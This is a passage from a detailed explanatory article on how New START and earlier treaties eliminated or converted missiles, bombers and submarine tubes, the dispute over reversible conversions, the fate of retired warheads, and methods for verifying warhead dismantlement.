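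Five years before the deadline, the United States was seven short of its final goal of 1,600, and the four successor states had made 82 percent of their required cuts. The magazine noted that Russia had kept up its reductions through a hard-fought election and President Boris Yeltsin's illness. By then the United States had also taken the missiles out of every launcher it still had to eliminate.

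## What changed when New START allowed lighter cuts and conversion?

The United States and Russia both wanted New START's procedures to be cheaper than START I's. In July 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev told their negotiators to simplify START I's system of checks and reduce its cost, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the official American commentary on the treaty. Russia had complained about the cost of destroying and converting weapons, as Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, recalled in a 2018 discussion on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

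Under New START, a weapon still counted toward the treaty's limits until its owner had carried out an agreed procedure. But the owner had to destroy less of the weapon than before, and had more freedom to alter it and keep it.

### What the owner had to destroy

| Item | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bomber | Cuts to the tail, wings and fuselage, then 90 days in the open | One cut, then 60 days in the open |
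| Solid-fuel mobile missile | Every stage and the front section, with inspectors watching | First stage only |
| Silo | 90 days in the open, no inspectors | 60 days in the open, and inspectors could visit during the first 30 |
| Submarine with its tubes removed | At least 10 days on view afterwards | 60 days on view afterwards |

Under New START, a crew could eliminate a bomber by cutting off a wing, cutting off the tail or cutting the fuselage in two. Any one of these was enough, because an aircraft needs all three parts to fly. The crew could not cut at an assembly joint, although START I had let crews remove wings there.

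A crew could eliminate a solid-fuel missile by blowing up its first stage, with no further steps required. It could instead burn out the propellant, then cut the empty casing in two or make a hole in it at least a metre wide. If it washed the propellant out, a hole was not enough and it had to crush the casing, flatten it or cut it in two, presumably because washing leaves the casing in better condition than burning does.

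The owner could keep the upper stages, which START I had required it to destroy for mobile missiles. This made sense because New START treated the first stage as the missile for types stored in separate stages, which included all the American types of the time. Spare upper stages could not fly by themselves, and any new first stage would have counted as a new missile once it left the factory.

New START was stricter than START I in a few places. It let inspectors visit destroyed silos, which under START I were checked only by satellite. It also required submarines to stay on view for longer after crews removed their launch tubes.

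Inspectors no longer had to be present when a crew destroyed a mobile missile or its launcher. They could instead inspect the results within 30 days of the owner announcing that the work was finished. They therefore lost the chance to measure a missile before it was destroyed, but every missile and heavy bomber now had a unique identifier that the other country could track through the records.

The owner could also collect eliminated mobile launchers or empty rocket casings and present them together. A casing presented alone had to lie in the open for 60 days, but one in a batch only for 30, during which inspectors had the right to visit. New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year, and inspectors made better use of a trip if they could see many casings at once.

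### Procedures of the owner's own

Under START I, a weapon that did not fit the protocol's destruction procedures, such as the tailless B-2, counted toward the treaty's limits until the joint commission agreed how to destroy it. For some weapons, New START let the owner devise a procedure and start using it before the other country approved it.

This freedom covered eliminating silos and converting bombers and submarine tubes. The treaty listed no procedures for liquid-fuel missiles, so the owner could use any method that left the missile inoperable. The owner could not choose its own method for destroying solid-fuel missiles, mobile launchers or submarine tubes.

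The owner had to describe a new procedure in a notification, which it could send after the work had begun. If the other country had questions, the two discussed them in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had replaced START I's joint commission. The other country could ask for a demonstration, but this might consist only of diagrams and photographs. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that the owner did not have to delay the work in the meantime.

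As an extra safeguard for conversions, a country had to show the other side's inspectors the first converted weapon of each type, so they would know what to look for on the rest. After that, each converted bomber had to stay on the ground at a viewing site for 30 days, and each submarine with converted tubes had to be available at its base for the same period.

### The last of the B-52Gs

The United States used the one-cut rule on 39 B-52Gs at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base. The B-52G preceded the B-52H, which the Air Force still flies. The 39 aircraft had long been retired, but they still counted under New START because they were intact.

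The last of them was number 58-0224. Air & Space Forces Magazine records that Boeing delivered it from its Wichita plant to the Air Force's flight test centre in California in January 1960. It spent much of its career at Loring Air Force Base in Maine and flew bombing missions over Vietnam from Guam.

On 19 December 2013, a crew cut off the bomber's tail. START I would have required further cuts to the wings and fuselage, but New START required only the first cut.

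The crew then lifted the tail onto a purpose-built cradle. According to a photo caption on the Davis-Monthan Air Force Base website, they set the cradle 30 degrees off centre and at least six feet from the fuselage so that Russian satellites could verify the elimination. If the crew had put the tail back in line and close to the fuselage, an overhead photograph might have shown what looked like a complete aircraft. Turning the tail took almost no extra effort and made the cut much easier to see.

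New START relied on satellites to confirm the elimination of bombers, so Russian inspectors did not need to visit Arizona. The Air Force had also stopped flying the B-52G. Russia did not need to determine whether a particular aircraft had carried cruise missiles, because New START counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead.

The Air Force was slow to scrap the remains. At the end of 2013, Davis-Monthan still held 97 B-52Gs that crews had cut up under the two treaties, along with 13 intact B-52Hs.

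### Why the United States converted weapons too

Scrapping retired bombers did not affect the forces the United States was using. In May 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that the country would keep up to 420 land-based missiles, up to 240 missiles on 14 submarines, and up to 60 nuclear bombers.

Each of the Navy's 14 ballistic missile submarines had 24 launch tubes. In *Is 720 the new 700?*, the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis (2010) pointed out that 240 missiles would fill 20 tubes on each of 12 submarines, with the other two in overhaul. He concluded that the Navy would disable four tubes per submarine under the treaty's conversion rules. The Navy did so, which removed 56 tubes from the count.

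The treaty's limit of 800 included empty launchers, to stop a country from keeping them in reserve and filling them quickly. Lewis's rough tally of the planned American force came to 795, counting only 20 tubes per submarine. If the other 56 tubes had counted as empty launchers, the total would have been 51 over the limit.

The Air Force began converting 41 B-52Hs to carry only conventional weapons in 2015 and finished by March 2017, according to *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026). Of these bombers, 30 are in the active fleet, 10 are in storage at Davis-Monthan, and one was lost in an accident.

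### What the technicians changed

While START I's rules for converting a bomber focused on the weapons bays and the attachment points under the wings, the B-52H conversion seems to have mainly involved electronics. The most detailed public description comes from a 2018 letter from Russia to the United States, quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

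According to the letter, technicians removed the "nuclear code enabling switch" and an interconnection box, and fitted a plate to block the switch. They also removed the relevant cable connectors and capped the ends of the wires. Judging by its name, the switch seems to have been part of the system the crew used to unlock its nuclear weapons. The aircraft could still fly and carry conventional bombs and missiles.

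As Podvig understood it, the Navy converted submarine missile tubes by removing the gas generators, which are part of the mechanism that ejects the missile, and bolting the tube covers shut. A missile could not have left a converted tube, but the tube stayed in the hull at its full size.

The Navy could have made a more lasting change. Under the treaty's protocol, a country could convert a tube by making it too short or too narrow for the smallest submarine-launched missile it deployed, by removing equipment needed for a launch, or by a method it devised itself. The Navy's procedure, which appears to have been the removal of launch equipment, let the submarines keep carrying missiles in their other 20 tubes.

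### Russia's complaint

On 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits took effect, Russia announced that it had met them but said it "cannot confirm" that the United States had made the converted tubes and bombers unusable for nuclear weapons. The complaint covered all 56 tubes and all 41 bombers. Those 97 items equaled about an eighth of the total the treaty allowed each country.

Russia also disputed the status of four silos that the United States used for training. START I had counted them, but the United States left them out under New START because they could not launch a missile. Podvig mostly agreed with the United States about these silos and thought a visit could easily settle the matter.

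Russia complained that the United States could undo the changes to the tubes and bombers. According to Podvig, the United States replied that New START did not explicitly require conversions to be irreversible, and that for as long as the treaty lasted, Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes were still disabled.

Podvig at first thought that Russia probably had a point. The treaty required the owner to convert a weapon so that the other country could confirm the result, and he took this to mean that Russia had to be persuaded. He wrote that the United States did not seem to deny that the tube conversion was reversible. A tube that could hold a missile again after some work looked to him more like an empty launcher, which would still count toward the limit of 800. He suggested pouring concrete into the tubes or something similar.

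He softened this view after a reader pointed him to the protocol's list of procedures. A country could use any one of them, and removing launch equipment was on the list. He concluded that Russia's case was weaker than he had thought, but that "there is still a point there".

Podvig's readers raised practical difficulties with a stricter rule. One said that filling the tubes with concrete would affect a submarine's buoyancy, and Podvig replied that the Navy need not fill the whole tube. The same reader pointed out that the tubes for one Russian missile had no gas generators. A rule naming the parts to remove would therefore have had to differ for each type of missile, while a rule about the size of the tube could have applied to every submarine.

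Podvig considered bombers a harder case because no bomber conversion is truly irreversible. He thought the conversion depended largely on a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment inside the aircraft. An inspector can see whether the socket is there, but it is harder to verify that the equipment behind it is absent. But he thought both countries understood this and had other ways to judge whether a bomber still had a nuclear role.

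New START also required nuclear and conventional bombers of the same type to look different, either from a satellite or to an inspector. Nuclear-capable B-52Hs now have a pair of prominent antennas on the rear fuselage. But visible differences could not resolve Russia's complaint, because they showed which aircraft the Air Force had converted, not whether those aircraft could still carry nuclear weapons.

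The dispute had started before 2018. Podvig had heard that in 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement, but no statement resulted. In April 2018 a Russian foreign ministry official said that Moscow would discuss extending the treaty only when the United States fully complied with it. Russia nevertheless agreed to the extension in early 2021.

The 97 items mattered less to the military balance than the dispute made it seem. Podvig noted that the United States could add many warheads to its existing missiles with or without the converted tubes. Russia's objection was stronger in principle, because it had credited the United States with reductions that a technician could reverse.

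The American answer also depended on repeated inspections. After these stopped in 2020, Russia could no longer check whether the tube covers were still bolted or the switches still missing, partly because it refused to resume inspections.

### Restoring the B-52Hs

Members of Congress began preparing to reverse the conversions well before the treaty ended. In 2023, a congressional commission on nuclear strategy recommended that the United States plan to restore the B-52Hs and reopen the submarine tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*.

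In June 2024 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would have required the Air Force to start restoring the bombers within a month of the treaty's expiry and finish by 2029. A Senate committee approved a similar requirement. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the country had to be ready for a world without treaty limits.

The committee's senior Democrat, Adam Smith, told the House that the Pentagon was "not interested in doing this" and that it would cost a great deal. But Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a research centre on air power, told Defense News that it would probably not be difficult. He thought the wiring was still in place and that technicians could reinstall the removed parts. He described the original conversion as a "hedge against future uncertainty", and Russia had complained about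 something similar.

The Air Force soon gave an estimate that supported Gunzinger. It expected to spend about $4.5 million to restore about 30 aircraft, or around $150,000 per bomber (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Brian Knight, of the office that manages the B-52, said the Air Force knew how to do the work and that it was "relatively easy". He thought crews could do most of it during maintenance the aircraft needed anyway. Brigadier General Erik Quigley warned that this would take some planning, because the Air Force schedules maintenance about two years ahead.

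The final law, which President Joe Biden signed in December 2024, was weaker than the bills. Section 1626 allows but does not require the Air Force to restore the bombers. If the Air Force does so, it must begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. The next year's defence act did not mention the subject. Some accounts still describe the restoration as a requirement, including the introduction to Scappatura and Tanter's article, although the article itself explains that the administration decides.

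When New START expired on 5 February 2026, 30 of the Air Force's 76 B-52Hs were still limited to conventional weapons. Soon afterwards, Global Strike Command told TWZ that it had the capability and training to give the whole fleet a nuclear role "if directed by the President". It would not comment on the posture of its forces, so it may not announce such an order. Photographs might show the change if restored aircraft receive the antennas that mark nuclear-capable ones.

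Until the Air Force gets more nuclear cruise missiles, restoring all 30 bombers would mainly let it spread the existing missiles over more aircraft. A B-52H can carry up to 20 of them, and they are the only nuclear weapon it is now authorized to use. Scappatura and Tanter calculate that the 46 bombers that kept their nuclear role could carry 920 missiles and that all 76 could carry 1,520. But they put the stock at only about 500, which 25 fully loaded bombers could carry.

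### The submarine tubes

Reopening the tubes looks harder. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to convert them "to accept additional missiles", as quoted by War on the Rocks, and the money became available on 1 March 2026. That is about $1.1 million per tube if all 56 are converted, although the actual cost may be higher or lower.

The Federation of American Scientists expected the work to take several months, possibly years, and to face significant opposition inside the government. On the day the treaty expired, TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reported that the effort required was still unclear.

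The tubes seem to have stayed closed since then. Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026) reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2026 that the United States had 14 Ohio-class submarines "with 20 tubes", or 280 in all. In October, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, by a naval officer (Howard, 2026), also put the number of tubes in operation at 20 per submarine.

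Both argued that the Navy would soon have too few tubes. It plans to replace the Ohio class with at least 12 Columbia-class submarines with 16 tubes each, or 192 in total. The first should arrive in 2028. Reopening the old tubes would help only until the Ohio-class submarines retire, which weakens the case for paying to do it.

### Cutting a bomber and converting one

Under New START, the United States got the same credit for cutting up a B-52G as for converting a B-52H, since each took one bomber off the total counted against the limit of 800. The United States gave up very little either way, because it had already stopped flying the B-52Gs and kept using most of the converted B-52Hs for conventional missions.

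Russia could see from a single satellite photograph that a B-52G had no tail, and it could take another whenever it liked. To check a B-52H, however, inspectors had to look at the electronics inside the aircraft, and what they saw could be out of date by the next visit. Conversion therefore took the owner little work partly because the other country had to keep checking.

The treaty's rules on damaged weapons show what a stricter standard for conversions might have looked like. A weapon disabled in an accident stopped counting if it was beyond repair. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that this included damage too expensive to be worth repairing. New START set no such test for conversions, and the B-52H conversion, which cost $4.5 million for 30 aircraft, would not have come close to passing one.

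A rule that strict might have forced the Air Force to cut up B-52Hs that it wanted for conventional missions, and the Air Force might then have resisted lower limits. Conversion did keep 41 bombers out of the nuclear force while the treaty lasted, provided the Air Force left them as the inspectors had seen them.

The treaty's expiry affected only the converted aircraft. Reattaching the tail of a B-52G would be a major structural repair to a bomber built around 1960, and no law provides for it. The ten converted B-52Hs in storage at the same base are intact, and Section 1626 does not specify whether the Air Force may restore them along with the 30 in service.

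## What happened to the warheads and nuclear material?

Crews destroyed thousands of missiles, launchers and bombers under the three treaties, but neither country had to destroy any warheads. The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* let the owner remove the nuclear device first, and START I made a similar exception for reentry vehicles. The State Department acknowledged this in the report that the White House sent to the Senate, which described the INF Treaty as eliminating a class of "weapon-delivery systems".

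The protocol doesn't explain the exception, but secrecy was surely one reason. Inspectors brought scales and tape measures, and a warhead's size, shape and materials would have helped a rival work out its design.

Safety was probably another reason. A warhead contains conventional explosive as well as plutonium or enriched uranium, so blowing up missiles with their warheads on board would have scattered radioactive material across the site.

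The material was also worth keeping, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are slow and expensive to make. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains American warheads, still takes components and materials from dismantled weapons for its modernization programmes, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024).

### The Pershing and cruise missile warheads

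The Pershing II carried the W85 warhead, whose yield could be set between 0.3 and 80 kilotons. According to Brookings' *Pershing II Missile Test Launch*, the United States rebuilt the W85s as air-dropped B61-10 bombs and sent them back to Europe.

The rebuilding is well documented. The United States made about 200 B61-10s in 1990 and 1991, while crews in Texas and Colorado were still burning Pershing II motors. The warheads probably returned to Europe as bombs, but this is harder to confirm because NATO does not publish which versions of the bomb it keeps there. The INF Treaty would have allowed their return, since it did not cover aircraft.

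The B61-10 was in the inactive stockpile by 2016, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B61 Thermonuclear Bomb* lists it among four versions that the United States consolidated into the B61-12. The B61-12 uses the nuclear parts of another version, the B61-4, so the consolidation does not mean that the Pershing warheads are inside the new bomb.

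Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that the United States made 400 W84 warheads for the ground-launched cruise missile and that they were redundant before production ended in 1988. They stayed in military warehouses in the United States until their formal retirement in 2006 and 2007. When technicians began taking them apart a few years later, the NNSA told him it would consider reusing their components.

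Some W84 warheads may have outlasted the INF Treaty, which had made them redundant. In October 2018, after Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, former officials suggested that the W84 could arm a new missile, according to *Existing Nuke Warheads Might Fit Bill for New INF-Range Missile, Ex-Officials Say* (Leone, 2018). The NNSA did not report that it had finished dismantling the W84s until its 2024 plan. The work had taken about 15 years, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

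Much less is publicly known about the Soviet warheads. Some of the uranium from the SS-20s may have ended up in American power stations, through a purchase described below.

### Taking a warhead apart

American technicians dismantle warheads at the Pantex Plant in Texas. They separate the conventional explosive from the pit, the plutonium core that starts the nuclear explosion. Pantex stores the pits, and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee takes apart the uranium components, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

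These steps can be years apart. In 1992, the United States withdrew the W69, a warhead for a short-range missile carried by bombers. Pantex finished dismantling the W69s in 1999, but Y-12 did not start on their uranium components until 2012.

Kristensen and colleagues report that the United States dismantled an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023. They estimate that about 1,342 retired warheads are still intact and awaiting dismantlement. At the 2023 rate, dismantling them would take more than 19 years.

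Those retired warheads are separate from the military stockpile of about 3,700, of which about 1,770 are deployed and 1,930 are in reserve. The government calls the reserve a "hedge" against technical failures and political surprises.

### Putting warheads back on missiles

Many long-range missiles can carry several warheads on a payload bus, a small powered stage that releases each one toward its own target. To reduce the load, a crew removes some of the reentry vehicles, which hold the warheads, and stores them. This destroys nothing, so a crew can later put them back, which specialists call "uploading".

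The Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, was designed to carry three warheads, but all 400 deployed missiles now carry one each. About half of them carry the W78 warhead, whose reentry vehicle is small enough for three to fit on one missile. If the Air Force put three W78s on each of those 200 missiles and kept one warhead on each of the others, it would have 800 warheads on land-based missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has 800 warheads available for these missiles.

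The Air Force has kept up the skills needed to put several warheads on a missile. It occasionally launches a Minuteman III with several unarmed reentry vehicles, and did so in November 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025). After New START expired, Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could load several warheads on each missile if the president ordered it. But some missiles would first need new payload buses, and TWZ found no clear estimate of the time or cost.

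The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research group that favours uploading extra warheads onto missiles, says it would take three to four years for the Minuteman force and months for the Trident missiles on submarines. The table combines these timings with estimates from Kristensen and colleagues and the Federation of American Scientists.

| American weapons | Warheads deployed | Warheads that could be added | Time needed |
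|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III missiles | 400 | Up to 400 | Three to four years |
| Submarine missiles | About 970 | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | Months |
| Bombers | About 300, stored at bomber bases | Up to 500 | Days or weeks to load those at the bases, longer for the rest |

The submarine force has two figures because planners would probably keep some missiles below a full load. A Trident missile can carry eight warheads but now carries four or five on average. If every missile carried eight, a submarine crew could not launch fewer than eight warheads at a time.

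Russia has a similar capacity to add warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia's deployed arsenal could grow by up to 60 percent.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, told senators in February 2026 that Russia might win a race to upload (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). A week after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect its limits as long as the United States did (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*). The United States had announced no plan to upload when TWZ covered the issue soon afterwards.

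The Shenzhen summit in November produced no specific reductions and no timetable for talks (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). Putin said the summit's declaration set no ambitious goals (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

### Attempts to go further

American and Russian leaders knew that their treaties did not require warheads to be destroyed. At Helsinki in March 1997, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on a framework for a third START treaty. The treaty would have cut each country to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. It would also have included, for the first time, measures to make warhead stocks more transparent and to destroy strategic warheads.

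The two presidents had agreed to start negotiating START III once START II took effect, which never happened. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and Russia then abandoned START II. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the 2002 Moscow Treaty as the next agreement to reduce strategic forces. That treaty limited deployed warheads but had no procedures for destroying them.

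A commercial deal achieved more. In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sell it to the United States. The uranium was about 90 percent uranium-235. Russian plants mixed it with much less enriched uranium until the blend was below 5 percent, which reactors can burn but which cannot be used to make a bomb. The 500 tonnes became more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel, and the last shipment left Russia in 2013. For much of that time, the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

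American monitors visited the Russian plants and measured the uranium before and after blending. They did not see the warheads being dismantled, so they could confirm that weapons uranium had been blended down, but not which weapons it came from or how many remained. The blending was hard to undo because Russia would have had to enrich the uranium again, and the fuel went to American reactors.

Plutonium is harder to dispose of, because almost any mixture of its isotopes can be used in a weapon and chemists can separate it from other materials. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Under a revised agreement that took effect in 2011, both planned to make it into reactor fuel. Using the fuel in a reactor would change the mix of isotopes and leave the remaining plutonium in highly radioactive spent fuel.

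The American fuel plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, ran far over budget. In 2016 the Obama administration proposed diluting the plutonium with other material and burying it instead. Russia objected that the United States could dig up the mixture and recover the plutonium, much as Russia later complained that the Navy could reopen converted submarine tubes. Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016 and signed a law withdrawing from it in October 2025.

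In 2018 the United States cancelled the plant it was building to turn weapons plutonium into fuel. Kristensen and colleagues note that the NNSA is now converting the unfinished building to produce new plutonium pits, with a target of 50 a year. The pits will go into new warheads, though probably not before 2032.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries had removed from weapons. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, including some without nuclear weapons, so the equipment had to avoid revealing anything about warhead design. By 2002 the three parties had developed methods and drafted a model agreement, but neither country put it into effect.

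### Why a warhead is harder to check than a missile

A modern American warhead fits inside a cone about as tall as a person, so it is far easier to hide than an SS-20 and its launcher. The United States keeps its warheads at an estimated 24 locations. A full storage bunker looks the same from above as an empty one.

Even deployed warheads are hard to count. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and look at its front end, where the owner had covered the reentry vehicles. They counted the covered objects and could use neutron detectors to confirm that any object the owner declared non-nuclear was not nuclear. They did not have to check what was inside the others, because the treaty counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as a warhead.

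Satellites could not make up for the loss of these inspections. The Federation of American Scientists cites an American report that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit during much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. Such uncertainty would be less likely for silos, which analysts can count from photographs.

Dismantling a warhead is harder to verify than destroying a missile. An inspector could watch a missile burn and then look at the casing. At a warhead plant, the owner would want to hide both the weapon and the work, and would bring out sealed containers. The inspector would need to know that a real warhead had gone in, that its plutonium was in one of the containers, and that nobody had switched anything on the way. Seals, cameras and room searches could help rule out a switch, but they could not show that the original object was a warhead.

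Radiation measurements can show that a weapon contains nuclear material, but they can also reveal more than its owner wants to disclose. In 1989, American and Soviet scientists measured the gamma rays from a nuclear cruise missile on a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. The rays' energies showed that the missile contained uranium and plutonium. With more sensitive measurements, a country could also learn about how much material was inside and how it was arranged.

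### Measuring behind a barrier

An information barrier is a way of measuring something secret and releasing only the answer to an agreed question. The Trilateral Initiative planned to use one for plutonium, and it would work roughly as follows:

1. The owner places a closed container in front of radiation detectors.
2. The detectors record gamma rays and neutrons and send the data to a computer inside a shielded enclosure, which has no connection to the outside.
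3. The computer checks the data against agreed thresholds. For example, it may test whether plutonium is present, whether the isotopes match weapons-grade material, and whether the mass is above a set minimum.
4. A green or red light shows the result for each test, and the computer erases the data.

American scientists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a plutonium component from a weapon. Britain and Norway later built a simpler one together to find out whether a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them could both trust it.

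The main difficulty is getting both sides to trust the machine. The owner worries that it might record secrets, and the inspector worries that it might show green regardless of what is in the container. One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspector choose one for the measurement and another to take away and examine. Both sides can also test the chosen machine before the measurement on material of known composition.

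The lights also don't prove that the object is a warhead. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum mass would pass all three tests in the example, so a country could present the lump and keep its warhead. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the object's full radiation pattern with that of a known warhead, but then a computer would have to store the secret pattern.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

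In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Microsoft Research proposed a comparison that never records the secret. They took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing why. Researchers have since applied these proofs to AI models whose weights must stay secret.

Their method fires neutrons through an object at a bank of detectors on the other side. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image like an X-ray. To prevent this, the owner loads each detector with a count before the test. Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000 for each detector. If the owner expects 300 neutrons to reach a detector through a genuine warhead, it loads 700. If it expects 450 at the next detector, it loads 550.

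The test then has four steps:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, preferably from a deployed missile, where the owner is unlikely to have put a fake. The owner presents another object that it says is identical.
2. The owner secretly prepares two sets of loaded detectors, which should be the same.
3. The inspector decides at random which set to use for the reference warhead and which for the other object.
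4. After firing the neutrons, the inspector reads the totals. If the objects match, every detector shows about 1,000, apart from random variation.

A uniform total of 1,000 contains no image of the warhead. The owner also has to vary the loaded counts randomly, so that the scatter in the totals is the same everywhere and reveals nothing about the warhead.

A cheating owner could load one set of detectors to match a real warhead and the other to match its fake. But it would not know which set the inspector would use on which object, so it would have an even chance of being caught each time. Its chance of going undetected in five tests would be one in 32.

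If an honest owner loads the wrong numbers by mistake, the totals will not be uniform, and the difference may reveal something about the warhead.

In 2016, a Princeton and Yale team reported an experiment using detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics for either side to tamper with. The team compared arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes and could tell when the pattern had changed.

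Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed another method that uses gamma rays and a foil whose composition the owner keeps secret. In 2018 they reported that it had detected a substitution in a mock warhead made with depleted uranium. These experiments showed that the physics works on simple objects. A real warhead would be more complicated, and its owner would have to let another country's inspectors bring a neutron or gamma-ray source near it.

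Checking that a warhead is absent may be easier, since an object without nuclear material usually has no nuclear secrets to protect. In March 2023 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and its partners tested this at Menzingen, a former air-defence missile site in Switzerland, where inspectors practised confirming that storage areas and containers held no nuclear weapons. Such checks could support a promise to keep warheads away from certain bases, but they could not show that anyone had dismantled the warheads.

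In 2025, scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described a neural network meant to improve this comparison. Trained on simulated warheads, it would use deliberately scrambled neutron signals to classify objects as real or fake warheads. If inspectors used it, both sides would have to trust the software as well as the detectors.

### Is it disarmament if the warheads survive?

The Pershing II's history supports the view that destroying delivery vehicles changes little. The United States burned the missiles but reused their warheads in bombs, and probably sent those warheads back to Europe. It also moved warheads from the retired Peacekeeper missile to the Minuteman III, as TWZ notes.

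*United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the United States had removed 324 launchers from its forces since New START took effect in 2011. The number of warheads counted on its deployed missiles and bombers fell by 381, equal to only about a tenth of the stockpile.

But a warhead cannot reach a target without a missile or aircraft to carry it. The United States had no ground-launched missile for its 400 W84s after 1991, and they stayed in storage from then on. The former officials who wanted to use them in 2018 would still have needed a new missile.

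Delivery vehicles are also expensive and slow to replace. The Pentagon now expects its new land-based missile, the Sentinel, to cost $141 billion and arrive several years late. The Air Force plans to buy 659, so each would cost about $214 million, including its share of the silos and control centres. Each of its new B-21 bombers cost about $692 million in 2022 prices, and the factory may build only seven or eight a year. A rival would have years to notice either programme, but might not see a crew add two warheads to a missile already in its silo.

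The treaties may also have reduced warhead numbers indirectly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms control with allowing enormous cuts in both countries' stockpiles, perhaps because they saw less reason to keep warheads they could not deliver. The cuts were voluntary, though, and military stockpiles worldwide are now growing. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

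Both views are partly right, and which is closer depends mostly on how many more warheads the surviving missiles and bombers could carry. The INF Treaty left the W84 warhead with no missile to carry it. New START left the United States with 400 Minuteman IIIs, about half of which could each take two more warheads from storage. Removing a warhead from one of those missiles lowered the count of deployed warheads while the treaty lasted, but destroying the missile would have eliminated room for all three.

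The argument that delivery vehicles are the scarce part is weaker than it was in 1987, because the United States now has trouble making warheads too. Congress wanted the NNSA to produce at least 80 plutonium pits a year by 2030, but the agency said in 2021 that it would miss the target. As long as new pits are scarce, the United States has more use for old warheads and their parts, and less reason to agree to destroy them.

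## What makes destruction cheap to verify?

Bombers and silos are easier to check than warheads partly because they are bigger, but the negotiators also chose procedures that kept the checking cheap. In September 1990, ten months before START I was signed, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States would spend $10 million to $50 million watching Soviet weapons being destroyed under the treaty. That was less than 3 percent of the treaty's expected one-time costs to the United States.

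None of the treaties sets out general principles for destroying a weapon. The procedures nevertheless follow a few consistent rules.

### Choosing what to damage

Crews had to damage a large part that the weapon could not work without, such as a bomber's tail, the top of a silo or the missile section of a submarine. Satellites can see parts of that size, and a country would struggle to replace them in secret. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, noted that a B-1B bomber is about 150 feet long. Building and using one requires a large assembly hall, a large airstrip, test facilities and guarded bases. The study judged that missile submarines could not be concealed at all. The switch that technicians removed from the B-52H also mattered to the aircraft's nuclear role, but satellites could not see whether it had been removed.

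Crews also had to do the damage where repair would cost about as much as replacement, so they made their cuts away from the assembly joints and sawed cruise missiles lengthwise. The procedure for the SS-23 launcher did not meet this standard because a welder could replace the missing piece of chassis, and Soviet crews did so on some vehicles.

The two countries agreed in advance on the step at which each weapon would stop counting, such as the cut that removed a bomber's tail. This gave the owner a reason to do the decisive damage promptly, and the countries did not have to argue about whether a half-demolished silo still counted.

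Letting the owner remove a weapon's secrets before destroying it probably saved a great deal of money. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, most of the cost of on-site inspection came from limiting what the inspectors could learn. The Congressional Budget Office cited reports that the United States had spent roughly $100 million protecting communications near the Soviet inspectors' post at Magna, Utah. That is at least three times the budget office's estimate of the cost of watching every Soviet elimination under the INF Treaty.

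### How long should the wreckage stay in view?

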